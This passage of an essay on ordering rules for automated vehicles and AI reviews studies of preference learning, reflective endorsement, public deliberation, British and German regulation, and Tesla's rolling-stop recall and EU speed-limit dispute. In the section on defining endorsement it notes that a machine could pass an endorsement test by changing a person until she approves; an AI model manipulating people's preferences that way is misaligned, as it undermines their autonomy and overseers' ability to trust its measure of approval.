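Both procedures apply the same rule to the same items, so they ought to agree. In fact people found fewer violations when they judged violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. On items where the people reporting features disagreed among themselves, the share rose as high as 63.3 percent, again for meals. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature reports "descriptive" labels. The word has a different sense there than in "descriptive norm" and refers to facts about an item.)

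The gap remained when the researchers told people in the feature-reporting condition the purpose of the judgment, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, so missing context doesn't explain it. Asking about violation instead of compliance made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who give verdicts let close cases go because a wrong verdict can harm somebody, while a wrong description is just a mistake.

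The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using people's direct verdicts as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations, although the accuracy results for comments were noisier. On average, the loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95 percent of the data.

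This is a problem for rulebooks, because their violation scores are computed from facts. Under the full-stop rule in the running example, even moving at 1 km/h counts as a violation. People who watched the same car and judged whether it broke the rule would probably be more forgiving. A designer who wants endorsed rules should therefore ask people whether the car broke the rule, as well as measuring its speed.

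The experiment is limited evidence because it used simple invented rules and online crowdworkers, and participants didn't have to say which of two conflicting rules matters more. Being lenient toward someone who breaks a rule also doesn't mean endorsing what they did. Someone can excuse a tired driver for rolling through a stop sign and still not want a self-driving car to do it.

### Structured reflection

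People may not stand by their quick verdicts after thinking about them. Balagopalan and colleagues themselves recommend collecting judgments under carefully designed conditions. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that has people reflect before it learns from them (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*).

The system sorts recordings of an AI agent's behavior into groups of similar ones and chooses the most typical recording from each group. The participant picks a value, such as respect, and explains whether each recording shows it. A language model uses her comments to guess which features she is relying on and to suggest others she might consider. She explains why each feature does or doesn't matter to her. If her view has changed, she goes back over the recordings.

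The language model then estimates the probability that each recording in a second pool is respectful (p₁) and the probability that it is disrespectful (p₀). Its uncertainty is 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, which is highest when the two probabilities are equal. The system shows her the recording it is most uncertain about, adds her explanation to the conversation and repeats the process until little uncertainty remains. In the studies, Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of each loop to save time. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation as input to classify new recordings on her behalf.

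In the first study, 21 participants at the University of Waterloo defined respectful behavior for an agent that picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards. In the second, nine others decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. After a reflective dialogue, everyone labeled 50 scenarios. The system predicted the apple labels with 68 percent accuracy, adjusted for the uneven number of respectful and disrespectful cases, compared with 59 percent for a similar system without the dialogue. In the car study, the scores were 65 and 53 percent, but with so few participants the true gain could be from 4 to 27 points.

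The car study is more relevant to rule hierarchies. Eight of the nine participants considered the number of casualties, and eight considered whether someone was breaking traffic law. Most combined their criteria conditionally and in a hierarchy, which looks more like a rulebook than a weighted sum. An ordinary small neural network learned their views more accurately than the dialogue system did, reaching 79 percent, but it trained on 30 labeled dilemmas from each person while the dialogue system used six. In the apple study, where participants disagreed more, the same kind of network reached only 59 percent with 30 examples. Reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ and examples are scarce.

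It is harder to tell whether reflection brought anyone closer to an endorsed priority. Seven of the 21 apple participants went back over the recordings, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They then produced the labels that Blair and colleagues used as the correct answers. Part of the gain may come from the system having a record of the conversation that shaped those labels, which its rival lacked. Nobody labeled the scenarios before the dialogue or again a month later, so the study can't show whether the new definitions were better or lasted.

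### What behavior cannot separate

Each of these methods needs a view about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that footage of behavior alone cannot supply one. Their proof splits a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habit and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward is.

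A driver who rolls through every empty stop sign may want to roll and do what she wants. She may instead want to stop but always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preference and roll anyway. All three explanations fit her observed behavior perfectly.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, absurd as they sound. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Once a program contains a description of the driver's behavior, each of the three explanations takes only a few more lines. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so any explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. The explanation most people would find reasonable might be that she cares about safety but underestimates rare risks and gets impatient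 near the end of a trip. That explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each of those tendencies is. A search for the shortest explanation will therefore tend to miss it.

Modeling temptation still requires an assumption about which preferences are really the agent's. If a driver plans at breakfast to stop at a stop sign and then rolls through it, the record doesn't show whether the plan or the act better reflects what she values. She may have forgotten at breakfast how tedious stopping is. Evans and colleagues assume that the undiscounted rewards are what the agent really values, which is reasonable, but their data don't establish it.

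Fairly modest assumptions may still be enough to infer people's priorities from their choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and derives conditions under which their choices identify exactly how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, even if they don't decide optimally. Suppose hedges block the view at some stop signs more than others. If a driver stops whenever the chance of a hidden car seems higher than 1 in 1,000, she is treating a missed car as 999 times as bad as a needless stop. Her choices there are much more informative than film of intersections with a clear view, where both choices were safe. But the record would be the same whether she chose that threshold or kept to it out of habit, against her better judgment.

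Armstrong and Mindermann also see reason for hope. They point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must already share some of the assumptions a program would need. A designer could try to collect those assumptions by asking people for their judgments, which is a good reason to combine methods.

### Whether there is anything to recover

The word "correct" suggests that a driver has a true order of priorities beneath her errors. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this idea, which they called preference purification. They argued that behavioral economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, but have no psychological grounds for thinking such an agent exists. If a program removed a driver's habits, moods and limited attention, she might have no ranking of time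 against stopping left.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection, that anyone who corrects preferences has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances distort a choice, and can't decide either from preferences alone. At a stop sign, the relevant information surely includes how often people crash there. It arguably also includes the time at stake, since three seconds at each of four signs a day adds up to about 73 minutes a year. Even though both facts could be true, a driver who has just heard one may endorse a different order of priorities from a driver who has just heard the other.

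The way an interviewer asks a question can change people's answers even when the facts stay the same. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They conclude that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. The participants who redefined respect after a language model made suggestions fit the same pattern.

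These objections are stronger against some methods than others. Subtracting biases makes sense only if something definite remains. Reflection doesn't require this, because a person may form a priority while thinking about it and then stand by it. Frankfurt's smoker can side with her wish to quit without having a hidden rational self. Blair and colleagues explicitly hold that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, and they built the dialogue to help people do so.

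Designers can also limit the prompt's influence by putting the same conflict to people in several ways, with different facts first, and keeping only the priorities that people endorse in every version. Where the answers depend on the wording, a rulebook can leave the rules unranked. This would produce a shorter list of priorities with better support. The list would not rank time against stopping, for example, if drivers' answers kept changing.

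### Defining endorsement

Kanwal and Tran try to define reflective endorsement mathematically. In their model, the AI's actions change both the world and the person's preferences and beliefs. A trajectory τ is the whole history of these changes up to a final time T. The function D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person would be with that history, judged by her preferences at the end, θ_T. D is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. An AI's way of acting is admissible only if D stays within a chosen tolerance ε.

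A machine could pass this test simply by changing the person until she approves, so Kanwal and Tran add other constraints. One limits how far and how fast the machine may shift her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Another requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average. For a reflective interview about driving, the baseline might be a group of drivers who thought about the same conflicts for the same length of time without any suggestions. If the interview shifted people's preferences much further than this group's shifted, the designer would have reason to distrust its results.

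The definition leaves a lot open, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. A designer has to decide how to measure dissatisfaction, how much to tolerate, which baseline to use and when to ask. The timing alone could reverse the verdict on rolling stops. A driver may see nothing to regret after a year without incident but will probably regret the habit the day after a collision, although her priorities at the stop line were the same throughout. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer period instead, which would help, but nobody has tested any version on real people. For now the definition is useful mainly for identifying the value judgments that a designer has to make and defend.

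A stable and well-informed endorsement could also be a bad guide for a machine. A driver might study the crash figures, reflect for a week and still put saving three seconds above a cyclist's safety. Gabriel argues that people who are fully informed and reason well can still want to harm themselves or others, so an AI that followed informed preferences might need further limits. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on the goals of alignment, he thinks values, such as moral beliefs and principles, are a better target.

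*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. A designer could then ask drivers what they paid attention to when they made a choice they are proud of. The answers would still differ between drivers, and the cyclist would have no say in them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) follows Gabriel in concluding that people have to agree on such principles together so that some do not impose their views on the rest.

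## The case for setting the order by regulation and public deliberation

In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Mark Sagoff admitted that he speeds on the highway and also wants the police to enforce the laws against speeding. He saw no contradiction, because he drives as a consumer pursuing what he wants for himself but votes and supports policies as a citizen judging what the community should do. A car that copied his driving would break the speed limits he wants enforced. People who want the order of rules settled in public think machines should follow his judgment as a citizen, which nobody can learn by watching him drive.

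### The consumer and the citizen

Sagoff's speeder, unlike the smoker who wishes she could quit, may have no regrets about speeding and no false beliefs about the risk. Suppose 100 drivers share a road, and each one who speeds gains 3 points, whatever the others do, but takes 0.05 points from every other driver through added risk. If all 100 speed, each loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 points to the others' speeding and ends up 1.95 points worse off than if nobody had sped. All 100 would therefore speed, but could still sensibly vote for enforcement. A program that corrected their driving for ignorance, temptation and habit would leave it unchanged.

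Sagoff goes further and argues that a citizen's view about speeding laws is a judgment that can be right or wrong, so the proper response is to examine the reasons for it. He calls it a category mistake for an economist to add that view to everyone's other wants and weigh it by how much people would pay.

Defenders of copying can reply that people give up little by supporting enforcement, especially if they don't expect a ticket. That reply is fair when the opinion concerns other people's driving, but weaker when the proposed rule would hold the person's own car to the limit, because she would then lose time on every trip. A public process lets people say directly whether they would accept such a rule for their own cars.

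### People who never chose the machine

If a manufacturer infers a car's priorities from drivers, or lets each owner set them, a cyclist in front of that car bears part of the risk but has no say in the decision. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that in a democracy, elected legislators are responsible for the rules that govern behavior, and that this responsibility extends to the priorities of automated cars.

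The argument is stronger at scale, because a manufacturer's ranking runs in every car it sells and so affects far more people than one driver's habits do. Reed and colleagues expect that, without a public decision, cars of different brands could behave differently in difficult situations. They report that the developers they talked to would rather have clear guidance than decide alone. They also reject the "ethical knob" that Contissa and colleagues proposed in 2017, which would let an occupant choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic setting. A passenger who chose the egoistic setting might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived, and the manufacturer would still have to decide what each setting does.

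Publishing the order also makes somebody answerable for it. If a car kills someone while following an order that a minister approved, the victim's family knows whom to blame and voters can remove the minister. If a program inferred the order from recorded trips, the family can still sue the manufacturer, but the lawsuit may leave the order unchanged.

### Reasons that footage cannot supply

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson distinguish two ways of giving a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine imitates what people do or approve of. In anchored alignment, designers tie its behavior to defensible ethical principles. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object that the mimetic approach derives what a machine ought to do from what people do. They favor a hybrid, in which principles set the conditions for an action to be permissible and observation establishes whether those conditions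 are met.

One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must remain consistent if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Consider a driver at a four-way stop who takes someone else's turn to save time. If everyone with that reason did so, nobody would reliably save time, so the principle rules it out. A driver who rolls through an empty intersection because she can see it is clear might pass the test, since she would still save three seconds if everyone in her position rolled. Footage can show that drivers do both things, but not which one passes the test. The principle also doesn't always favor the written law, so someone who wants to require full stops needs another reason, such as how often drivers wrongly believe an intersection is clear.

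In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz made a related objection to learning values by inferring a reward function from behavior. They argued that ethical judgment depends on norms, on how events unfold over time and on what someone would have done in other circumstances. For example, a driver who stops at a stop sign only because she has seen a police car would roll through once the car left. The three researchers also recommended a hybrid design.

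Reed and colleagues list three practical problems with training a car on examples alone. Collisions are rare, so no dataset covers every situation that leads to one. The examples don't include the reasons behind the behavior, which the car would need in a new situation. And the manufacturer may be unable to explain a particular decision to a court. The third problem is less serious for a rulebook whose priorities a program inferred from data, because anyone can read the result. But the order can still lack a justification. An engineer could show a judge that the car ranked saving time above coming to a full stop and still be unable to explain why it should have.

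These arguments for principles don't by themselves favor a public process, because a philosopher working alone could write a better-reasoned order than the one a majority votes for. Hume's objection applies to votes as well as to footage, so defenders of a public process need a premise too, usually that people who have to live with a rule are entitled to a say in it. Public hearings give them that say, and also force supporters of each order to give reasons that other people can challenge.

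### Orders that commissions and parliaments have set

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. When harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life first and accept damage to property or injury to animals if that prevents injury to people. It may not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features. The commission thought nobody could properly standardize a decision between one life and another. Germany wrote the priority of human life into its law on autonomous driving in 2021. That priority fixes the top of a rulebook's order but leaves most of the rest open, including how a car should weigh three seconds against a full stop.

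In 2020, a group of experts made twenty recommendations to the European Commission. As Reed and colleagues summarize it, the first was that automated cars should at least not increase physical harm to their users or other road users, compared with a suitable benchmark from ordinary driving. The fourth was to consider carefully when a car might be permitted to break traffic rules. The experts thus treated the law's place in the order as an open question. Three of them, including Nick Reed, later tried to answer it in the 2021 paper.

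Britain chose a standard that its courts already apply to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what a court would expect of "a competent and careful driver". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as such drivers. This standard is closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one because it refers to how people ought to drive. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted, or competent but not always careful.

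The draft lists ten principles for self-driving cars but doesn't rank them. Among other things, a car should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. It should also respond to hazards in time to avoid or minimize harm, behave predictably, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. If a merging car can avoid a hazard only by briefly exceeding the speed limit, the principle on traffic law favors staying within the limit and the principle on hazards favors speeding up, so the developer would have to choose.

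The tenth principle deals with copying human drivers. If a developer uses data from them, the department wants those data to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". Filtering the data this way could reverse the result at the stop sign. With all 100 recorded approaches, the program in the running example favored time over the full stop by 9⁶⁰ to 1. Given only the 20 approaches in which the driver stopped, it would favor the full stop by 9²⁰ to 1, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ to 1. The choice of data would then determine the order before the inference begins. The result also depends on how the developer applies the filter, because a driver who obeys the rules almost everywhere else may still roll through this sign.

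None of this is final. The consultation opened in June 2026 and was due to close on 9 September (law firm CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The department then had to analyze the responses, and Parliament has to approve the finished statement before it takes effect (industry association techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

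### What people say when they deliberate

In deliberative research, participants get information, time and a chance to argue before they give their conclusions, whereas a survey can record opinions formed in a few seconds. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) used this deliberative method to study what the public thinks of "careful and competent" as a standard for self-driving cars.

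Researchers ran six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants watched an introduction to automated vehicles and questioned an expert. They then sorted driving scenarios, discussed a trip to a hospital and decided which kinds of safety evidence they would trust. They also answered a survey roughly a week before the workshop and another afterward.

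Before the workshops, 37.9 percent of respondents called the standard reasonable, 44.8 percent were unsure and 17.2 percent rejected it. Afterward, 72.6 percent called it reasonable, 16.7 percent were unsure and 10.7 percent rejected it. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The organizers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above average ones, and they acknowledge that this may have raised support more than the phrase alone would have. Participants accepted the standard only when they understood it as better than average driving. The shift therefore reflects opinions of the standard as the organizers explained it, and another explanation might have produced a different result.

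Participants wanted the government to set the standard and were wary of letting companies set their own standards or assess themselves. When asked which safety evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose collision and injury data from actual use. They mostly described good driving in terms of behavior, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely in terms of crash rates. In the urban drivers' workshop, the group agreed that arriving without incident isn't enough if the driver broke rules on the way.

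The groups differed on how strictly a machine should follow the rules. Rural drivers wanted a car to cross road markings where a safe maneuver required it, and some worried that rigid compliance would frustrate other drivers into doing something dangerous. Rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely, though their list of expectations also allowed it to break the law to avoid an accident. That exception implies a short order, with avoiding collisions above traffic law and traffic law above convenience. That group had only 11 people, but the contrast is a good reason to consult people who don't drive, since a ranking learned from driving data would leave them out completely.

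The workshops couldn't settle a full rule hierarchy because nobody asked participants to rank the rules. Participants discussed a benchmark that Parliament had already adopted. The researchers also warn that their sample doesn't represent the country, and they recommend testing the wording on a representative sample.

Other British exercises have used larger groups or more time. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* brought together more than 150 people in five places in late 2018, and each person attended three workshops. The UK government's *Great self-driving exploration* held workshops over three consecutive weeks and surveyed 4,027 people in areas without the trials as a baseline. Such a comparison group helps separate the effect of deliberating from a general change in public opinion. The 2026 study could not separate the two.

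Developers of language models have also asked the public about rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained a model on each list, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and revised the document on some points where people disagreed with it. Anthropic's participants voted on each principle separately, so their list did not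 rank the principles. In both cases the company made the final decision about what to adopt.

### Laws that expect judgment

It is hard to make a car put the law first when laws are written for people who use discretion. Reed and colleagues point out that British law requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and neither phrase specifies a maneuver. A car driving at the speed limit in bad weather could still break the law by driving carelessly. Driving on the pavement is an offense, but drivers have a defense if they did it to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. Police tolerance of small violations is harder to extend to automated cars, because they record their speed throughout a trip and prosecutors could in principle charge the operator for every lapse.

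Reed and colleagues examined published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to find out where informed people would allow exceptions. The commission had received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities, private individuals and others. Some respondents opposed ever letting an automated car speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that existing tolerances allowed for inaccurate speedometers and human inattention. They also thought a car should never start a maneuver that it can complete safely only by speeding.

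Others would allow a car to speed briefly to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops. Some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Some would also let the car match the speed of surrounding traffic. But nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, and respondents would not support speeding just because the passenger asked.

Respondents' views on letting a car mount the curb depended on the reason. Most would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, provided it protected pedestrians and cyclists. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Respondents who would allow it to avoid a collision but not to keep traffic moving are ranking safety above the curb rule and the curb rule above traffic flow. All the respondents chose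 to take part, so these proportions don't describe the public, but the pattern suggests that many people who accept exceptions for safety don't want cars to have general permission to break rules.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a more ordinary conflict. In the scenario, a passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car comes up behind a cyclist traveling at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibits crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

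The only specialist with a legal background was also the only one to say explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the line, because following too long could disrupt traffic, make the cyclist nervous, frustrate the passenger or lead someone behind to take a risk. They treated safety as non-negotiable and compliance with the law as conditional. Two of them had earlier described following traffic rules as a moral baseline. A public body that asked only about the general principle would have missed the exception they made.

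The interviewers had asked what would happen next, and the experts offered their opinions about what should happen unprompted. A different group, asked directly, might have divided differently, especially since the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. Still, the two kinds of answer resemble Sagoff's distinction. The experts often mentioned getting to work on time when they predicted that a human would take over and pass the cyclist, but they talked more about the effects on other people when they explained why the car ought to pass.

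The exceptions the experts would make to strict compliance therefore give limited support to copying drivers. They would put some practical aims above a road marking, as many drivers do, but they wouldn't put a passenger's hurry above safety. One thought automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it, but should match the speed of traffic when keeping to the limit would be riskier.

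### Writing down the exceptions

A government that accepts such exceptions has to specify them in a form a car can use. Reed and colleagues propose that legislators set an "ethical goal function", which scores possible actions by how well they serve values the public has agreed on, with road safety as the main one. The car would calculate whether breaking a rule scores better than obeying it. If safety dominates the function, a car could speed up to avoid a collision while merging but couldn't roll through a stop sign to save three seconds. Manufacturers could still compete on comfort or driving style within the function's limits, but owners couldn't change the function.

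Reed and colleagues concede that nobody has yet supplied such a function. They also recognize that it is hard to decide when it should apply. If it always applies, the car may recalculate every traffic rule. If it applies only in exceptional situations, somebody has to define them in advance, although they are exceptional partly because nobody expected them. A ranked list with stated exceptions would be easier for the public to read and debate, but would fit unusual cases less well. Reed and colleagues would test proposed functions in simulation before a vote and revise them if cars later behaved in ways the public rejected.

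The objection that statutes rarely rank their own rules is therefore correct about current practice, including Britain's draft, but it doesn't show that legislators can't rank them. The German rule on human life is already a coarse ranking, and the responses about mounting the curb suggest that people can agree on more detailed priorities when given a concrete case.

Regulation is slow, though. The British law commissions began their review in 2018, and the government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. A car company can change its software many times in nine years. Part of the delay comes from consulting people, so a faster process could easily lose some of the legitimacy that justified regulation. Regulators can reduce the problem by setting a few priorities in law and keeping the details in guidance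 they can revise faster.

Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Britain's act allows a standard above careful and competent driving, and some respondents and workshop participants wanted one. The Department for Transport proposed careful and competent driving, partly because industry respondents had told it that nobody could define or measure a higher standard and partly because it expected a higher one to delay the cars. It also cited research suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. techUK welcomed the department's choice and asked the government to apply the principles flexibly. The law firm Stewarts wanted cars to take active steps to minimize risk, while the draft only has them "seek to" minimize it (Clinch and Chamberlayne, *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*).

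The industry may be right about measurement, and a delay could lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than people, so this doesn't prove regulatory capture. But each side could publish its objections and address them to a department that has to justify its decision to Parliament. A manufacturer that infers its order privately from driving data faces no such requirement, and its commercial interest in the result is at least as strong.

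## Two disputes over cars that copied drivers

Tesla has twice given its cars priorities similar to those drivers act on, and regulators objected both times. The American dispute was about stop signs and ended in a recall. The European dispute is about speed limits. Tesla and Germany had reached a compromise by the start of December 2026, but EU member states had not yet voted on the system.

### The rolling stop

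In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars go through stop signs without stopping, as 80 of the 100 drivers in the running example did. The cars belonged to customers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. With the feature, a car could go through an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

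Tesla later had to describe the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's resulting *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a good enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

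In rulebook terms, the feature ranked avoiding collisions first and put travel time above the full stop at intersections that met the conditions. Elsewhere, the full stop ranked above travel time. Tesla's engineers programmed this order. A network trained on the 100 drivers might have learned to roll through stop signs without requiring any of these conditions, or requiring only the ones those drivers happened to respect. The dispute was therefore about whether a car should be allowed to follow drivers' priorities, and it didn't test whether inferring them from data is safe.

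Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and January 19, 2022, and decided the next day to remove the rolling-stop feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars and required only a software update. The recall report's only safety reasoning is that entering an all-way stop without fully stopping may increase the risk of a collision. After 15 months of use, Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature. That is weak evidence of safety, because the report doesn't give the number of rolling stops. But the recall was formally voluntary, so NHTSA never had to prove that rolling under Tesla's conditions was more dangerous than stopping.

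Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, called this a very bad new power for the agency. In replies to his readers, he argued that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe. Many countries rarely use stop signs. They use yield signs or roundabouts, where drivers keep moving if the way is clear, and he said those countries have better safety records than the United States. He also pointed out that a car moving at the speed of a rolling stop can stop in 1.1 feet.

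The stopping distance is about right for hard braking on dry pavement, but it leaves out the time the car needs to detect a person. Half a second of delay would add about 4 feet. The comparison between countries is weaker, because the countries also differ in road design, speeds and driver training. If yield signs are better, a city can replace the stop sign, so that everyone at the intersection knows what to expect.

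Templeton's other objection concerns NHTSA's authority. In his view, the agency judges whether a car is safe to sell, and it has never banned a car for being able to go 100 mph or for having cruise control that a driver can set to 100. An ordinary car will drive through a stop sign unless the driver brakes. Tesla's system slowed for the sign, and NHTSA objected that it didn't stop completely.

However, a driver who sets her cruise control to 100 mph knows which law she is breaking and when. A reader of Templeton's post quoted the safety specialist Philip Koopman as saying that people who chose the rolling-stop mode didn't know what they were agreeing to, because Tesla disclosed the exact behavior only in the recall. The reader also quoted him as saying that they would still be liable if the car hit a child. Templeton accepted that many users didn't know, but replied that the prototype did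 vastly more dangerous things, though only the rolling stop was deliberate.

That difference counts against the feature, because a company that deliberately ranks saving time above a legal duty needs a reason, while someone who makes a mistake doesn't have to defend it. Tesla couldn't justify that ranking by pointing to its customers' choices if many of them never knew they had made one.

The written law prevailed on the stated ground that collisions might increase. The recall report contains no measurement of that increase by either side and nothing about whether drivers would endorse the feature.

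### Violations nobody chose

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the reports mostly involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. The agency started with reports of 58 incidents and 23 injuries. Fourteen of the incidents involved a crash or fire. Several of the red-light cases were at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

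A failure that recurs at one intersection suggests the system misread that signal, though some of the cars apparently stopped completely before running the red light. As with the speeding driver who may have misread the limit, roadside film can't show whether a car mistook the red light for green or ranked travel time above obeying it.

In a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, beginning 30 seconds before the violation. Each timeline has to include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, what it planned to do and how it warned the driver. With those records, NHTSA could tell errors of perception from errors of priority far more reliably than anyone can with human drivers. When it sent the letter, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that companies must file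 and four media reports, and the case was still a preliminary evaluation.

NHTSA is treating this differently from rolling stops. It considers the driver responsible for obeying traffic law while FSD is on, so it is mainly asking whether the system acts too suddenly for a driver to supervise it.

A passenger in a robotaxi has no such responsibility. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 cars, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency must first decide whether to grant the request for an investigation.

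### Tesla's case for matching traffic

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later, which is how the rolling-stop feature could remain in use for 15 months. In the European Union, an authority must approve a system first, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Tesla therefore had to argue for its car's priorities before it could sell FSD there.

The main obstacle was UN Regulation 171, which sets requirements for driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), Article 39 of the EU's approval rules allows a manufacturer to get approval for a technology that conflicts with such requirements if it shows that the technology is at least equally safe.

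Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of the company's evidence, argues that FSD and Regulation 171 are incompatible by design. FSD's core is a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans." Tesla claims that obeying traffic rules, keeping a safe distance and driving predictably emerge from this training. The system then chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimization, which Tesla says doesn't fit regulations that prescribe fixed responses. On this view, many of the regulation's limits would stop the car from doing safe things it has learned from people.

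Someone has to decide which human driving counts as "high quality and safe" before the network imitates it, as with the filtered data in Britain's draft principles.

Tesla's argument is reasonable for rules about how to carry out a maneuver. For example, one of its five exemption requests concerns a cap on sideways acceleration, which a car might briefly exceed in an otherwise smooth turn. The argument is much weaker for speed, because a program can cap whatever speed the neural network proposes. Tesla's system already has a maximum speed, which the driver can adjust as a percentage of the speed limit, and using a neural network doesn't prevent Tesla from setting that maximum at the limit itself.

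In its fifth request, Tesla asked for permission to raise the car's maximum speed in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected speed limit. It supported this with a study of 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, and in 99.9 percent it drove no faster than the fastest of them. For 708 samples, the second figure would mean a single exception.

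The study measures how well the car copies other drivers. Every sample came from a time when the car was above the detected limit, so the results can't show how often that happens. Some samples may not involve speeding, since the detected limit can be wrong. Because the benchmark is the surrounding traffic, a car doing 70 km/h on a street with a limit of 50 would pass if everyone else was doing 72. To use this result as evidence of safety, Tesla would also need to show that matching traffic is safer than obeying the limit.

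Tesla also reports that rates of major collisions in North America were 40 to 69 percent lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it didn't control for weather, congestion or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. Even if FSD caused the whole difference, the figures wouldn't show that exceeding the speed limit contributed to it, because FSD could be safer than a person by avoiding distraction and could be safer still at the legal speed.

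### Two ways to exceed a limit

The European version of FSD has two functions that can make a car exceed the speed limit, and people arguing publicly about "speeding Teslas" often treat them as one.

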